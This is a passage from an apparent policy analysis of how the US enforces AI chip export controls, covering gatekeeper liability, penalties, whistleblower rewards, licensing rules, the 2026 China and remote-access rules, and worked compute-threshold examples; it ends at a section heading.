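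Shell companies are a reason to think direct penalties on diverters are too weak. Suppliers also have little commercial reason to refuse a diverter, because they earn as much from that sale as from any other and the harm falls on national security or public safety. The firms in the supply chain differ mainly in how well they can block a diverter and how much it costs them to recognise one.

The chip designer is best placed to block violations, given NVIDIA's dominance, and it can control its distributors by contract. US law already makes large companies police third parties in other fields. *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* (Van Loo, 2020) found that environmental, employment and consumer-protection rules, among others, penalise large companies that fail to do this, which means a firm cannot always escape responsibility by outsourcing. *The New Gatekeepers*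 (Van Loo, 2020) describes how such companies write inspection rights into their contracts and then pressure or punish violators.

NVIDIA could likewise require distributors to account for every server, and stop supplying any distributor that could not. A distributor might fear losing its supply more than a fine, because it would have no other source of the same chips. Van Loo warns that badly designed duties of this kind create unaccountable private power. A distributor cut off by mistake would have to appeal to NVIDIA, which has no obligation to handle the appeal as a court would.

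The foundry can also block a buyer, but only if it knows whom it is serving. TSMC made chips for Sophgo, a Chinese company, that turned out to be Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processors. BIS responded in January 2025 with a rule requiring foundries to investigate their customers. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, was still asking the government to enforce it. The November 2026 rule now requires foundries to make ownership checks as well, but such requirements do not deter firms that expect BIS to ignore violations.

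A server maker has several competitors, so a buyer it turns away can try another. But it has assets that BIS can reach, and it needs to stay on good terms with the chip designer. Its maintenance work also provides information with little extra effort. A repair request from the wrong country is strong evidence of diversion, and the server maker should contact any customer with thousands of servers who never asks for a repair. Repair requests are more useful for monitoring large installations than single machines, which can change hands several times before anyone needs a spare part.

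Distributors are the weakest gatekeepers, because a refused buyer can easily find another distributor or set one up. But they are often the only firms that deal with the next customer, so leaving them out would lose information that nobody else has. The authority could require distributors to check their customers and also make the designer or a surety liable for their failures.

A cloud provider can easily detect violations because it stays in contact with its customer. It is less able to block them, because the customer can move to another provider, perhaps in a country where providers don't have to enforce the restriction. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar's bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) describes a proposal to require US cloud companies to find out whether specified foreign entities are using American data centres to train AI models. A law limited to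 American companies would push some of those entities towards foreign providers.

Lenders finance many large purchases of AI chips, often with the chips as collateral, which gives them their own reason to know where the chips are. Anti-money-laundering law already requires banks to identify their customers' beneficial owners. But a state-backed buyer can pay cash, so lenders cannot reliably stop a purchase.

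A duty to report suspicious clients may suit lenders better than a duty to refuse them business. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposal by Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels, modelled on anti-money-laundering rules, that would make professional gatekeepers report suspected wrongdoing by their clients. Making the report would satisfy this duty, but existing liability would continue. Under such a rule, a bank could tell BIS that a borrower's servers had disappeared without having to prove where they went. The rule would be too weak for a cloud provider with good evidence that a restricted company was using its machines, because the company could finish its training run while the report awaited review.

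Adding gatekeepers does not always add scrutiny. If the designer, the server maker and the distributor are all liable but rely on the same forged statement about who will use the servers, all their checks are worthless. The authority would do better to give each firm a different fact to verify, such as the buyer's ownership, the delivery site or the machines' later repair history.

### Penalties after harm, or permission before the sale

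An authority can let firms judge the risk themselves and make them pay for any harm they cause, or it can set safety rules in advance. Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) compares the two. Liability has the advantage when firms know more than regulators about the risks of their activities. It also saves administrative work, because officials and courts act only when harm occurs. Regulation has the advantage when firms could not pay for the harm they might cause, or would probably not be sued for it.

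Chip diversion looks like a strong case for regulation, for two reasons. Diverted chips might help build a better weapon or a dangerous model, and the resulting harm could cost far more than the seller's assets. A victim would also struggle to trace the harm to a particular shipment, and there may be no victim who could sue.

Knowledge about the risk is more evenly divided between the seller and the government. The seller has met the customer and seen the order, while the government may have intelligence that the customer is a front. A licence application combines this information before the chips leave, which is useful for a large sale to an unfamiliar buyer. For eight chips going to a well-known university, the delay probably does more harm than it prevents.

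The US export control system is advance regulation with penalties for breaking it. Its fines come after the sale, but they are not liability for harm in Shavell's sense. BIS can fine a company for shipping without a licence even if nobody has misused the goods, and a seller that obtained a licence honestly and followed its conditions owes nothing if the buyer later causes damage. Shavell thought that a mixture of regulation and liability would often work best, because rules leave out things that a firm knows about its own business. A statute could add liability by making a gatekeeper liable for diversion that it should have prevented, even if it followed every formal step.

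### Strict liability and the reason not to ask

How carefully a seller checks its customers depends on whether ignorance is a defence. If US export law requires a licence because of an item's specification, its destination or a listed buyer, a company that ships without one is liable for a civil penalty whatever it believed. But many end-use controls apply only if the company has "knowledge" of the forbidden use or user.

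Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. BIS can infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards facts or deliberately avoids learning them. In its customer guidance, BIS tells exporters not to "self-blind", but says they have no duty to verify what a customer tells them unless there are red flags.

Suppose a seller thinks there is a one in seven chance that a buyer is a front, which is far from no suspicion but also far from a high probability. If the seller asks more questions, it may confirm the suspicion, lose the sale and create documents that investigators can use against it. If it accepts the buyer's signed statement, it gets paid and can argue later that it didn't know. The prohibition on wilful avoidance deters the crudest version of this, but BIS would have to prove what the seller chose not to find out.

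Under strict liability, a seller can't avoid a penalty by staying ignorant of diversion. Suppose 2 percent of a seller's new customers are diverters, a $20,000 background check would expose half of them, and BIS catches a quarter of diverted shipments and fines the seller twice their value. For a $10 million order, the check reduces the seller's expected fines by 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.25 × $20 million, or $50,000, which is more than the check costs (ignoring the profit on lost sales). For a $1 million order, the reduction is only $5,000. The seller would skip the check on any order below $4 million, and a diverter who knew that would split its purchases into smaller orders. An authority using strict liability may therefore still need to require some checks on small orders.

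Under strict liability, BIS can also penalise a company for an honest mistake. It could impose a civil penalty on Applied Materials whether the company had misread the rules or deliberately evaded them. According to the settlement agreement quoted by Kharon, the company had "incorrectly concluded" that substantial work in Korea could turn its machines into foreign-made goods, outside the EAR. Arnold & Porter (2026) emphasise instead that BIS cited evidence of active evasion after sending the company an "is informed" letter in 2020. Criminal charges would have required proof of wilfulness. The company said, as reported by Azernews, that the Justice Department had closed its investigation without action.

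Sellers facing strict liability may overcomply by refusing lawful customers whose ownership is hard to check. They may also avoid auditing their own past sales for fear of finding violations. A reasonable compromise is to keep strict liability for failing to carry out specified checks, but sharply reduce the penalty for a company that did them properly and was still deceived. Sellers would then benefit from doing the checks regardless of what they found.

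### Rewarding companies that report themselves

A company that discovers an old violation has to decide whether to tell BIS. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that an authority can get violators to confess without weakening deterrence by fining those who do slightly less than they would expect to pay, on average, if they kept quiet.

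In the running example, the trader faces a 25 percent chance of a $20 million fine, an expected cost of $5 million. If the authority reduced the fine to $4.9 million for traders who confess, the trader would do better to report the sale. The offer would barely affect the decision to make the sale, because the expected cost of breaking the law would still be about $5 million. Investigators could then spend their time on those who had not confessed. With chips, an early report might also let the authority recover the servers or have the rental stopped.

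BIS's penalty guidelines give companies less reason to disclose serious violations. If a company discloses an egregious violation, the starting penalty is up to half the statutory maximum, or $10 million here, which is twice the expected penalty for staying silent. Based on those numbers alone, a company would disclose only if it thought BIS had more than a 50 percent chance of catching it. The guidelines partly offset this by treating a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as a reason for a heavier penalty, and BIS often sets penalties well below the starting figure.

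GlobalFoundries, an American chip manufacturer, benefited from this flexibility in 2024, after it reported to BIS that it had sent 74 shipments of wafers worth $17.1 million to a company on the Entity List. BIS accepted that the cause was a data-entry error and set the penalty at $500,000. That was about 3 percent of the value of the goods, while Applied Materials paid 200 percent. A discount that large is sensible for mistakes, but if deliberate diverters could get it too, they could sell first, confess afterwards and keep most of the profit.

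### Paying insiders to come forward

Diverting a large shipment takes several people, and any of them could report it. If six people know about the diversion and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. In the running example, that is just enough to make the shipment unprofitable if BIS acts on the report and collects the fine.

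The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, in the version the US Senate passed, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fine collected because of their information. On a penalty the size of Applied Materials', that would be roughly $25 million to $76 million. The information must be new to the Commerce Department and provided voluntarily. Foreigners can qualify, which matters because much diversion happens abroad, but people on the Entity List and certain other US lists cannot.

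The bill would generally exclude people from awards if they learned of a violation through compliance, internal audit or similar work. They could still qualify if 120 days had passed since they told the company, or if they reasonably believed that the company was obstructing an investigation or that disclosure was necessary to prevent significant financial harm. The 120-day wait would give the company a chance to report itself first. Whistleblowers could report anonymously but might have to identify themselves to collect an award. The department would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if it was, open an investigation. An employee who suffered retaliation could sue in a US federal court for reinstatement and double back pay, but this would do little for workers abroad, such as a warehouse worker in Malaysia.

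The Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026, according to wtfvote.us. A House committee had approved a companion bill on 22 April, according to Congress Docket. PolicyRisk reports that the House version would pay whistleblowers only if the fine collected exceeded $1 million. The Senate's bill was still pending in the House on 11 June. That day, whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026) described rewards as a tool that had worked in other areas of enforcement. The site belongs to a law firm that represents whistleblowers and would gain clients from the Act.

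The closest model is the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, which also pays 10 to 30 percent. It received about 3,000 tips in fiscal year 2012, its first full year, and more than 18,000 in 2023, when it awarded almost $600 million. This shows that insiders respond to rewards, but not how much fraud the programme prevented. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde, 2018) found that cases involving whistleblowers ended in larger penalties and longer prison sentences. However, most of those cases predate the programme, and the punishments may have been harsher because whistleblowers are drawn to the worst frauds.

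Securities cases also tend to involve companies that can pay. Under the chip bill, an insider who exposed a shell company that could not pay its fine would get nothing. The bill is meant partly to reward tips that lead to forfeited property, but its award formula counts only fines. Congress could fix this by paying informants a set amount for each restricted chip that the authorities recover. An employee of a shell company would then have a reason to report a warehouse full of servers before the servers were moved.

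## Licensing chip sales

A licence requirement makes sellers wait for official permission before shipping chips, whereas fines and whistleblowers' tips usually come after the chips have left. It also shifts the burden of proof from BIS, which has to prove that a sale was illegal before it can impose a penalty, to the applicant, who has to show that the sale should go ahead.

The applicant also has to name the buyer, the intermediaries and the intended use, which an investigator would otherwise have to piece together afterwards. Lying in an application is itself a violation, so BIS can punish a seller who invented an end user even if nobody finds the servers. Licensing works on sellers that want to keep trading lawfully but doesn't stop smugglers who never apply, so it affects restricted buyers only as far as they depend on law-abiding sellers.

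### From filing to shipment

Suppose an American distributor has a $10 million order for AI servers from a foreign data centre company, and the sale needs a licence. The distributor applies through the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) online system, listing the chips, the price, the final user, the purpose and everyone who will handle the shipment. BIS has nine days to refer a complete application to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. A department that misses the deadline counts as having no objection.

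If the departments disagree, a committee chaired by Commerce decides. A department that loses can appeal to more senior officials and finally to the president. The whole process should take no more than 90 days, but that limit excludes time BIS spends waiting for missing information, so a difficult case can last much longer.

An approved licence covers a stated quantity of chips and normally lasts four years. Its conditions might require the buyer to keep the chips at a named site, or the seller to report each delivery. The seller must keep records for five years. Breaking a licence condition is a violation, just as shipping without a licence is.

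In fiscal year 2023, BIS received about 38,000 licence applications for goods of all kinds, took an average of 38 days to process each one and denied about 2 percent. The low denial rate is weak evidence of how strict BIS is, because sellers rarely apply when they expect a refusal. BIS has roughly 600 employees to write rules, review licences and investigate violations. By August 2025, staff departures and stalled decisions had left thousands of applications waiting. An agency of that size can closely review a few hundred chip deals, but probably not every server sold abroad.

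### What each review standard costs

Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant gives it a strong reason to approve one. Under case-by-case review, it starts with no default answer. Suppose foreign buyers place 1,000 server orders a year, and 20 come from buyers who plan to divert the servers. A strict presumption of denial blocks all 20, along with nearly all of the 980 honest orders. If case-by-case reviewers catch half of the diverters' orders and wrongly refuse 3 percent of the honest ones, 10 diverters' orders get through and about 29 honest ones are refused.

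If the other 951 honest buyers' finished servers sit in a warehouse for 60 days and financing costs 10 percent a year, the delay costs about $164,000 per order, or $156 million in total. These figures exclude the value chips lose as newer models arrive. A presumption of denial makes sense when the authority wants to keep chips from everyone in a group, or when one wrong approval could be disastrous. Applying it to ordinary buyers in friendly countries would be far too expensive.

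Under blanket approval, officials review the buyer instead of each shipment. Since 2007 BIS has run a validated end-user programme, in which a committee from several departments examines a foreign company's ownership, record and security. The committee must approve a company unanimously but can remove one by majority vote. Once a company is approved, suppliers can send specified goods to its approved sites without individual licences. If 20 large companies placed 600 of the 1,000 orders, those orders could ship immediately, and officials would have two and a half times as long to review each of the other 400.

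A mistaken blanket approval does more damage than a mistaken licence because it covers every later shipment. The approved company also risks building a business around a status that the government can withdraw. In August 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw this status from Samsung's and SK Hynix's factories in China at the end of the year.

Exempting small orders from licensing saves time for honest small buyers and for reviewers, but it encourages diverters to split their purchases. The 2025 diffusion framework would have let each buyer outside the embargoed countries receive chips with a combined TPP of 26.9 million a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Ten shell companies with the same owner could have bought about 17,000 a year if nobody noticed the connection.

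### Country tiers and the diffusion framework

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to combine all four approaches in its diffusion framework of January 2025. The framework required licences worldwide, with exceptions for transactions that had a low risk of diversion or benefited the United States (BIS, 2025).

Eighteen allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy almost freely. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Macau and countries under US arms embargoes. Every other country, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Singapore, had a national cap of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 49,900 H100s at 15,832 TPP each. A government could roughly double its cap by agreeing on security arrangements with the United States.

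Large cloud companies could avoid the national caps by becoming validated end users. A company headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 favoured countries could build data centres in capped countries if it kept at least 75 percent of its AI compute in the favoured group and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. BIS hoped these rules would keep most of the world's AI compute in friendly countries and stop Chinese companies from obtaining it through third countries. The caps also limited the damage from a bad approval, since a corrupt or careless country could pass on no more chips than its cap allowed.

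NVIDIA and Oracle objected that the framework was overreach and would send customers to Chinese suppliers. Countries in the middle group, some of them NATO members, disliked being ranked below their neighbours. The Trump administration said the framework would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries. It dropped the framework two days before most companies had to comply, so nobody knows whether the caps would have worked. To enforce them, BIS would have had to keep a running total for every capped country, a heavy task for an agency that already had a backlog.

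### Making the foundry prove that a chip is harmless

A seller can apply for a licence only if it knows that the chip needs one, and a foundry may not know how fast a customer's chip will be. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in its foundry rule, also from January 2025, that contracts may forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design file, and that performance is hard to judge from the file anyway. A customer can also have another firm package several pieces of silicon into a faster product. Earlier guidance treated a chip with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors as suspicious, but BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the control threshold.

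The rule presumes that any logic chip made with an advanced process, roughly the 16-nanometre generation or newer, is a controlled data-centre chip that needs a licence to go anywhere in the world. The foundry can overcome the presumption if an approved designer vouches for the chip, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS chose these tests because they depend less on the customer's honesty. A foundry knows which process it is using, and the packager can tell it how many transistors the product has.

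BIS created a temporary category of authorised designers so that production could continue while it vetted chip designers. They had to be headquartered in Taiwan or certain friendly countries, have no parent company in an embargoed country or Macau, and give the foundry information that it would pass on to BIS. From 13 April 2026 they also had to have applied for full approval, and their temporary status would end 180 days after they applied, even if BIS had not yet decided on their application.

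A presumption like this would probably have caught the order that TSMC filled for Sophgo, since the customer's own assurance would not have been sufficient. A Malaysian start-up with a large but harmless chip would also have to obtain approval or a licence before a foundry could deliver it. This burden is tolerable because few companies design such chips. Applying the same presumption to every server buyer would produce far more applications.

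### Registered handlers and the opioid failure

The United States has much longer experience with controlling a whole supply chain through approved firms. Under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, only companies and people registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) may make, distribute or dispense controlled drugs. Manufacturers and distributors of the strongest opioids must report their transactions to the DEA. Distributors must also report suspicious orders, which the regulations define as orders that are unusual in size or frequency or that depart substantially from a customer's normal pattern.

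On paper, the rules for distributing controlled drugs are stricter than any in the chip trade, but over two years distributors still sent nearly 9 million hydrocodone pills to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. The distributor McKesson filled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs from its Colorado warehouse between 2008 and 2013, and reported 16 of them as suspicious. It paid $150 million in 2017 to settle federal claims, after paying $13 million in 2008 over similar failures.

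Registration failed to stop this partly because nearly everyone involved was registered. Doctors wrote the prescriptions, licensed pharmacies filled them, and many of the pills were diverted only after a patient had collected them. The distributors also earned money from the orders they were supposed to question. A pharmacy could increase its orders gradually until a huge quantity looked normal for that customer. It could also buy from several distributors, none of which could see what the others were sending.

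The DEA collected the transaction reports, so it could see the combined totals, but it made little use of them to stop shipments. The Justice Department's inspector general concluded in 2019 that the DEA had been slow to respond to the crisis. The DEA also sets a national production quota for each of these drugs. Between 2002 and 2013 it let the oxycodone quota rise by about 400 percent, treating much of the growth in demand as medical need.

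A registration scheme for chips would keep unknown traders out and make every lawful reseller easy to find. But a buyer could divide an order among several registered resellers, just as a pharmacy could. BIS would need to add up sales across resellers and owners, and have someone who could stop the next shipment if the total looked wrong. AI servers would be easier to track than pills in that there are far fewer of them and each is valuable enough to justify its own record.

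### The January 2026 rule for China

In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but only for applications that met a long list of conditions. The rule, published in the Federal Register (2026), covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The second limit covers memory speed, which TPP leaves out. On the manufacturers' published specifications, the thresholds divide three well-known chips as follows:

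| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Eligible for case-by-case review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| NVIDIA B200 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |

The thresholds seem to have been drawn around particular products, since the MI325X passes the TPP test by less than 1 percent.

Only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau qualify. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial. One reason to prefer direct exports is that the chips, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, must then pass through the United States, where officials can have them tested and collect a 25 percent charge.

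The volume cap limits exports of a chip to China and Macau to 50 percent of the total shipped to customers for use in the United States since the chip's launch. The explanatory part of the rule measures this in units and the binding text measures it in TPP, but the limit is the same for a single unchanged model. If American customers had bought 1 million H200s, NVIDIA could send 500,000 to China. The allowance grows with American purchases, so it stops growing when American customers switch to a newer chip. NVIDIA would also have to certify that the exports would not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from chips for American users.

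Before each shipment, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips match the specifications in the application. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States, test the chips there and have no stake in the deal beyond its fee. It may test a sample that it chooses from each batch. BIS can disqualify the laboratory at any time for any reason. Testing should catch a manufacturer that ships a faster chip under an approved name, but it doesn't help BIS check the buyer, which is harder.

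For the buyer, BIS relies on know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which cover who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. The exporter must obtain a description of the Chinese buyer's KYC procedures and physical security, and certify that the chips are not for military or weapons users. It must also list any cloud customers who will use the chips remotely and are located, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela. A buyer that rents out the chips needs BIS's permission to transfer models trained on them to anyone not listed in the application.

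These conditions require the right information, but most of it comes from the buyer, and a cloud company's customer list can change the week after it applies. *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026) reports two criticisms of the rule. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security argued that the certifications would be hard to verify because a buyer can redirect chips once they are in China. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that no permissive policy towards China could be enforced well enough to protect national security. BIS reserved the right to confirm the certifications by any method, but a Chinese company has a strong incentive to describe its military customers as civilian, and an American exporter has little ability to find out.

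### What BIS approved, and what arrived

Licence applications are normally confidential, but on 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used his powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish records of NVIDIA's and AMD's applications to sell to China. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips and BIS approved more than 879,000. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) gives the period as December 2025 to May 2026 and lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

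BIS approved about a quarter of what companies requested. The low share could reflect careful review or the rule's limit, since the approved total is close to the most the rule would allow. Khawam had written in March that the 50 percent cap would let China acquire nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. That many chips is more than 17 times the basic cap that the diffusion framework would have given a country such as Poland.

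The committee objected that Alibaba and Tencent are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. A listed company is not automatically a "military end user" under the EAR, so BIS could approve the sales without breaking its own rule. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), citing Bloomberg Law, adds that some buyers joined the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. The committee also said NVIDIA had proposed using possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries. If that is right, the licence applications gave officials a chance to spot them before any chips moved.

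Very few of the approved chips seem to have reached China. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow the sales, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its rule five weeks later (BIS, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The Financial Times reported that in early February the State Department was still holding up licences for a security review, and that Chinese customers were waiting to learn the terms before ordering (summarised in Reuters, *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department*, 2026). Later that month a Commerce official told Congress that NVIDIA had sold none of the chips to China (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026).

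By May about ten Chinese companies had approval, for up to 75,000 chips per licence, but The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reported that Beijing had told its technology companies to wait. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House committee that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to Shepardson and Freifeld. In August China started admitting H200s for ByteDance and Tencent under its own import licences, according to James (2026), *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated summary of the November release, quotes NVIDIA as saying it had since stopped shipping H200s to China.

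China therefore gained much less compute than the government approved for sale. The approvals show how much the government was willing to let China buy, which changed within months. Khawam recounts that the administration banned NVIDIA's weaker H20 chip in April 2025, reversed the ban a few months later, and allowed the much faster H200 in December. Career officials can review an application carefully, but the president can quickly change the policy they apply, partly for trade reasons.

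### Congress and the AI Overwatch Act

The AI Overwatch Act is meant to limit that discretion. The version that Mast's committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026 would treat AI chips much like weapons. According to Khawam, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress 30 days before approving sales of H200-class chips to China or other countries of concern, and Congress could block the sale by joint resolution. Commerce would have to deny every licence for faster chips, with no waivers. The same ban would cover H200-class products first marketed after 1 January 2026, to discourage manufacturers from designing chips just below the limit.

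The bill would also cancel existing licences for these chips and freeze new ones until the administration sent Congress a strategy for staying ahead of China in AI. But it would exempt trusted American cloud companies from some licensing requirements when they put chips they own in data centres abroad.

Congress has had the same power over arms sales since the 1970s. Khawam counts about 300 resolutions to block them, none of which succeeded, because the president can veto a resolution and Congress rarely has the votes to override him. The notice period has still been useful, because the State Department usually consults the relevant committees first and often delays a sale when a senior member objects. A similar notice for chips would have made public debate possible before BIS approved the sale of 879,000 chips, instead of six months afterwards.

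The Senate's version differs. FDD Action's *S. 4456, AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), an endorsement from April, describes a bill that combined the 30-day notice with certifications by Commerce. In July its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, secured a place for it in the Senate's annual defence bill. His *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) lists an 18-month ban on exporting the most advanced chips to countries of concern. For less advanced chips, Commerce would have to certify that the sale would not reduce American supply, break existing controls on users or give unauthorised parties remote access. The measure also rules out blanket approvals, so a validated end-user programme could not replace individual licences for these sales.

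On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the act to the final defence bill. This was the last approval the act needed to be included, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), but Congress still had to pass the bill. The act would make it harder for a president to loosen the rules on the fastest chips. For H200-class chips, the Commerce Department would certify to Congress much of what exporters now certify to the department. Both the department and exporters would still depend on what the Chinese buyer told them.

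## Licensing overseas data centres that rent out chips

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't get a licence to buy an H100 could lawfully rent one in another country. BIS had held in opinions from 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the EAR, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains.

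The opinions mattered little until the United States began restricting chips that people commonly rent. Renting is nearly as good as buying for an AI developer, because the developer can download a model trained on rented chips and keep it when the contract ends. The headquarters test applied only to the company acquiring the chips, so a Malaysian-owned data centre passed even if all its customers were Chinese.

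BIS addressed this with the remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so companies must already comply while BIS collects public comments through 19 January 2027.

### What triggers the licence requirement

The main provision is a new section of the EAR, § 744.24. A supplier needs a licence to export or re-export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of compute in total to companies already covered by the headquarters test. Both direct and indirect access count, so a customer can't avoid the rule by renting through a middleman.

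The requirement covers AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The EAR usually exempts a foreign-made product if only a small share of its value comes from controlled US parts. Morrison Foerster point out that suppliers can't use that exemption here, so a server assembled in Taiwan around a US-origin chip is still covered.

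The rule uses the EAR's usual definition of knowledge, which includes awareness of a high probability. A seller that has seen a Chinese developer's lease on most of a data centre can't claim ignorance. It is much harder to show that a seller knew who would use a new data centre that had not yet signed any customers. The rule's ownership checks should make it riskier for a seller to avoid asking who the users will be.

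The test applies to the data centre where the chips will be used, not to the customer who will use them. So once a site provides more than the threshold to restricted companies, chips meant for its other customers also seem to need a licence.

BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial for chips that a Chinese company buys for its own data centre outside China. The difference makes some sense, because an independent operator can end a rental if it learns that the customer lied. But case-by-case review does not ban large rentals to Chinese companies, and a future administration could approve many of them without changing the rule.

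### How many chips the threshold allows

In H200s, at 15,832 TPP each, the threshold is equivalent to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 757.96$$

An operator can provide a restricted company with up to 757 H200s without a licence. The faster B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the limit of 12,000,000 TPP allows 333 of them. In eight-chip servers, the operator would exceed the limit with its 95th H200 server or its 42nd B200 server. Ninety-five eight-chip H100 servers, at 10.2 kilowatts each, draw about one megawatt before cooling and networking, a small share of a modern data centre's power.

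That is still a useful amount of compute. A well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of an H100's 16-bit speed. Over a year, 757 of these chips would perform

$$757 \times 989.5 \times 10^{12} \times 0.4 \times 31{,}536{,}000 \approx 9.4 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so a restricted company could come close to that level without anyone needing a licence. The largest models take far more compute, and a year is a long time to wait for one training run. The threshold therefore seems designed to hold back the biggest Chinese developers while leaving ordinary business customers alone.

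TPP measures speed, not total work. A company that rented 1,500 H100s for one day would exceed the threshold while using less than 1 percent as much compute as the company that kept 757 running all year. A limit on total operations would match the danger of a training run more closely, but the operator would have to meter each customer's use, and a seller could not tell in advance whether a customer would reach the limit.

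### An operator with two linked sites

Consider a Japanese operator with data centres in Osaka and Fukuoka, both full of H200s. It has three customers:

| Customer | H200s in Osaka | H200s in Fukuoka | TPP that counts towards the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese bank | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| German carmaker | 0 | 700 | 0 |
| Singaporean company with a Chinese ultimate parent | 500 | 300 | 12,665,600 |

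The Singaporean company is restricted because of its parent. Its chips in Osaka come to 500 × 15,832 = 7,916,000 TPP and those in Fukuoka to 300 × 15,832 = 4,749,600. Neither site exceeds the threshold alone, but their total does, and the rule applies to the total if the data centres are "linked". According to Morrison Foerster, linked data centres are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two buildings that shared only an owner and a billing system would presumably not count as linked.

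The operator could apply for a licence, cut the Singaporean company's allocation by 43 chips to 757, or separate the two networks. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider whether to keep restricted customers' compute separate from everyone else's. Real separation would stop the customer from using the 800 chips as one system. But engineers can reconnect two networks quickly, and an inspector at the Osaka data centre would probably not notice.

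Suppose the operator chooses the smaller allocation, and the German carmaker then sublets 100 of its chips to a company in Beijing, bringing the total for restricted companies to 857. Whether this exceeds the threshold depends on whether compute for unrelated restricted companies is added together. Wiley describe the threshold as applying to compute for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refer to "companies". The Bureau of Industry and Security uses both terms in explaining the rule. A cautious operator would add together the compute for all restricted companies and forbid its customers to sublet without permission.

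Whether the operator needs a licence could also depend on what the Singaporean company does with the chips. BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show each user, because it does not think they pose the same threat to national security. If the company used all 800 chips to rank products for an online shop, the operator would not need a licence. But the company could use the same chips to train a language model the next day. The operator can't easily tell the two uses apart, so it would rely heavily on the customer's word.

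### Customers who spread their rentals

The threshold applies to each data centre or linked group, so a restricted company can avoid it by renting from several operators. Twenty unconnected operators could each supply the company with 757 H200s, or 15,140 in all, without needing a licence, and none of them would know the total. Opioid buyers similarly used several distributors.

Spreading the chips across distant data centres makes them less useful for training one large model, because the chips must constantly exchange results and the connections between sites are slow. Distance matters much less when serving a finished model to users, because each request can go to a different site. Small experiments and the generation of training data are also easy to divide between sites. The threshold therefore probably obstructs large training runs more than these other uses, although BIS says it wants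 to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models.

If the customer connected the twenty sites with its own software, BIS could argue that the sites were linked, since digital links count. But the operators might not know about the connection. To enforce a limit on the customer's total compute, an authority would need reports from every operator and a way to recognise the same customer under different names.

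### Changes of use, and services that already existed

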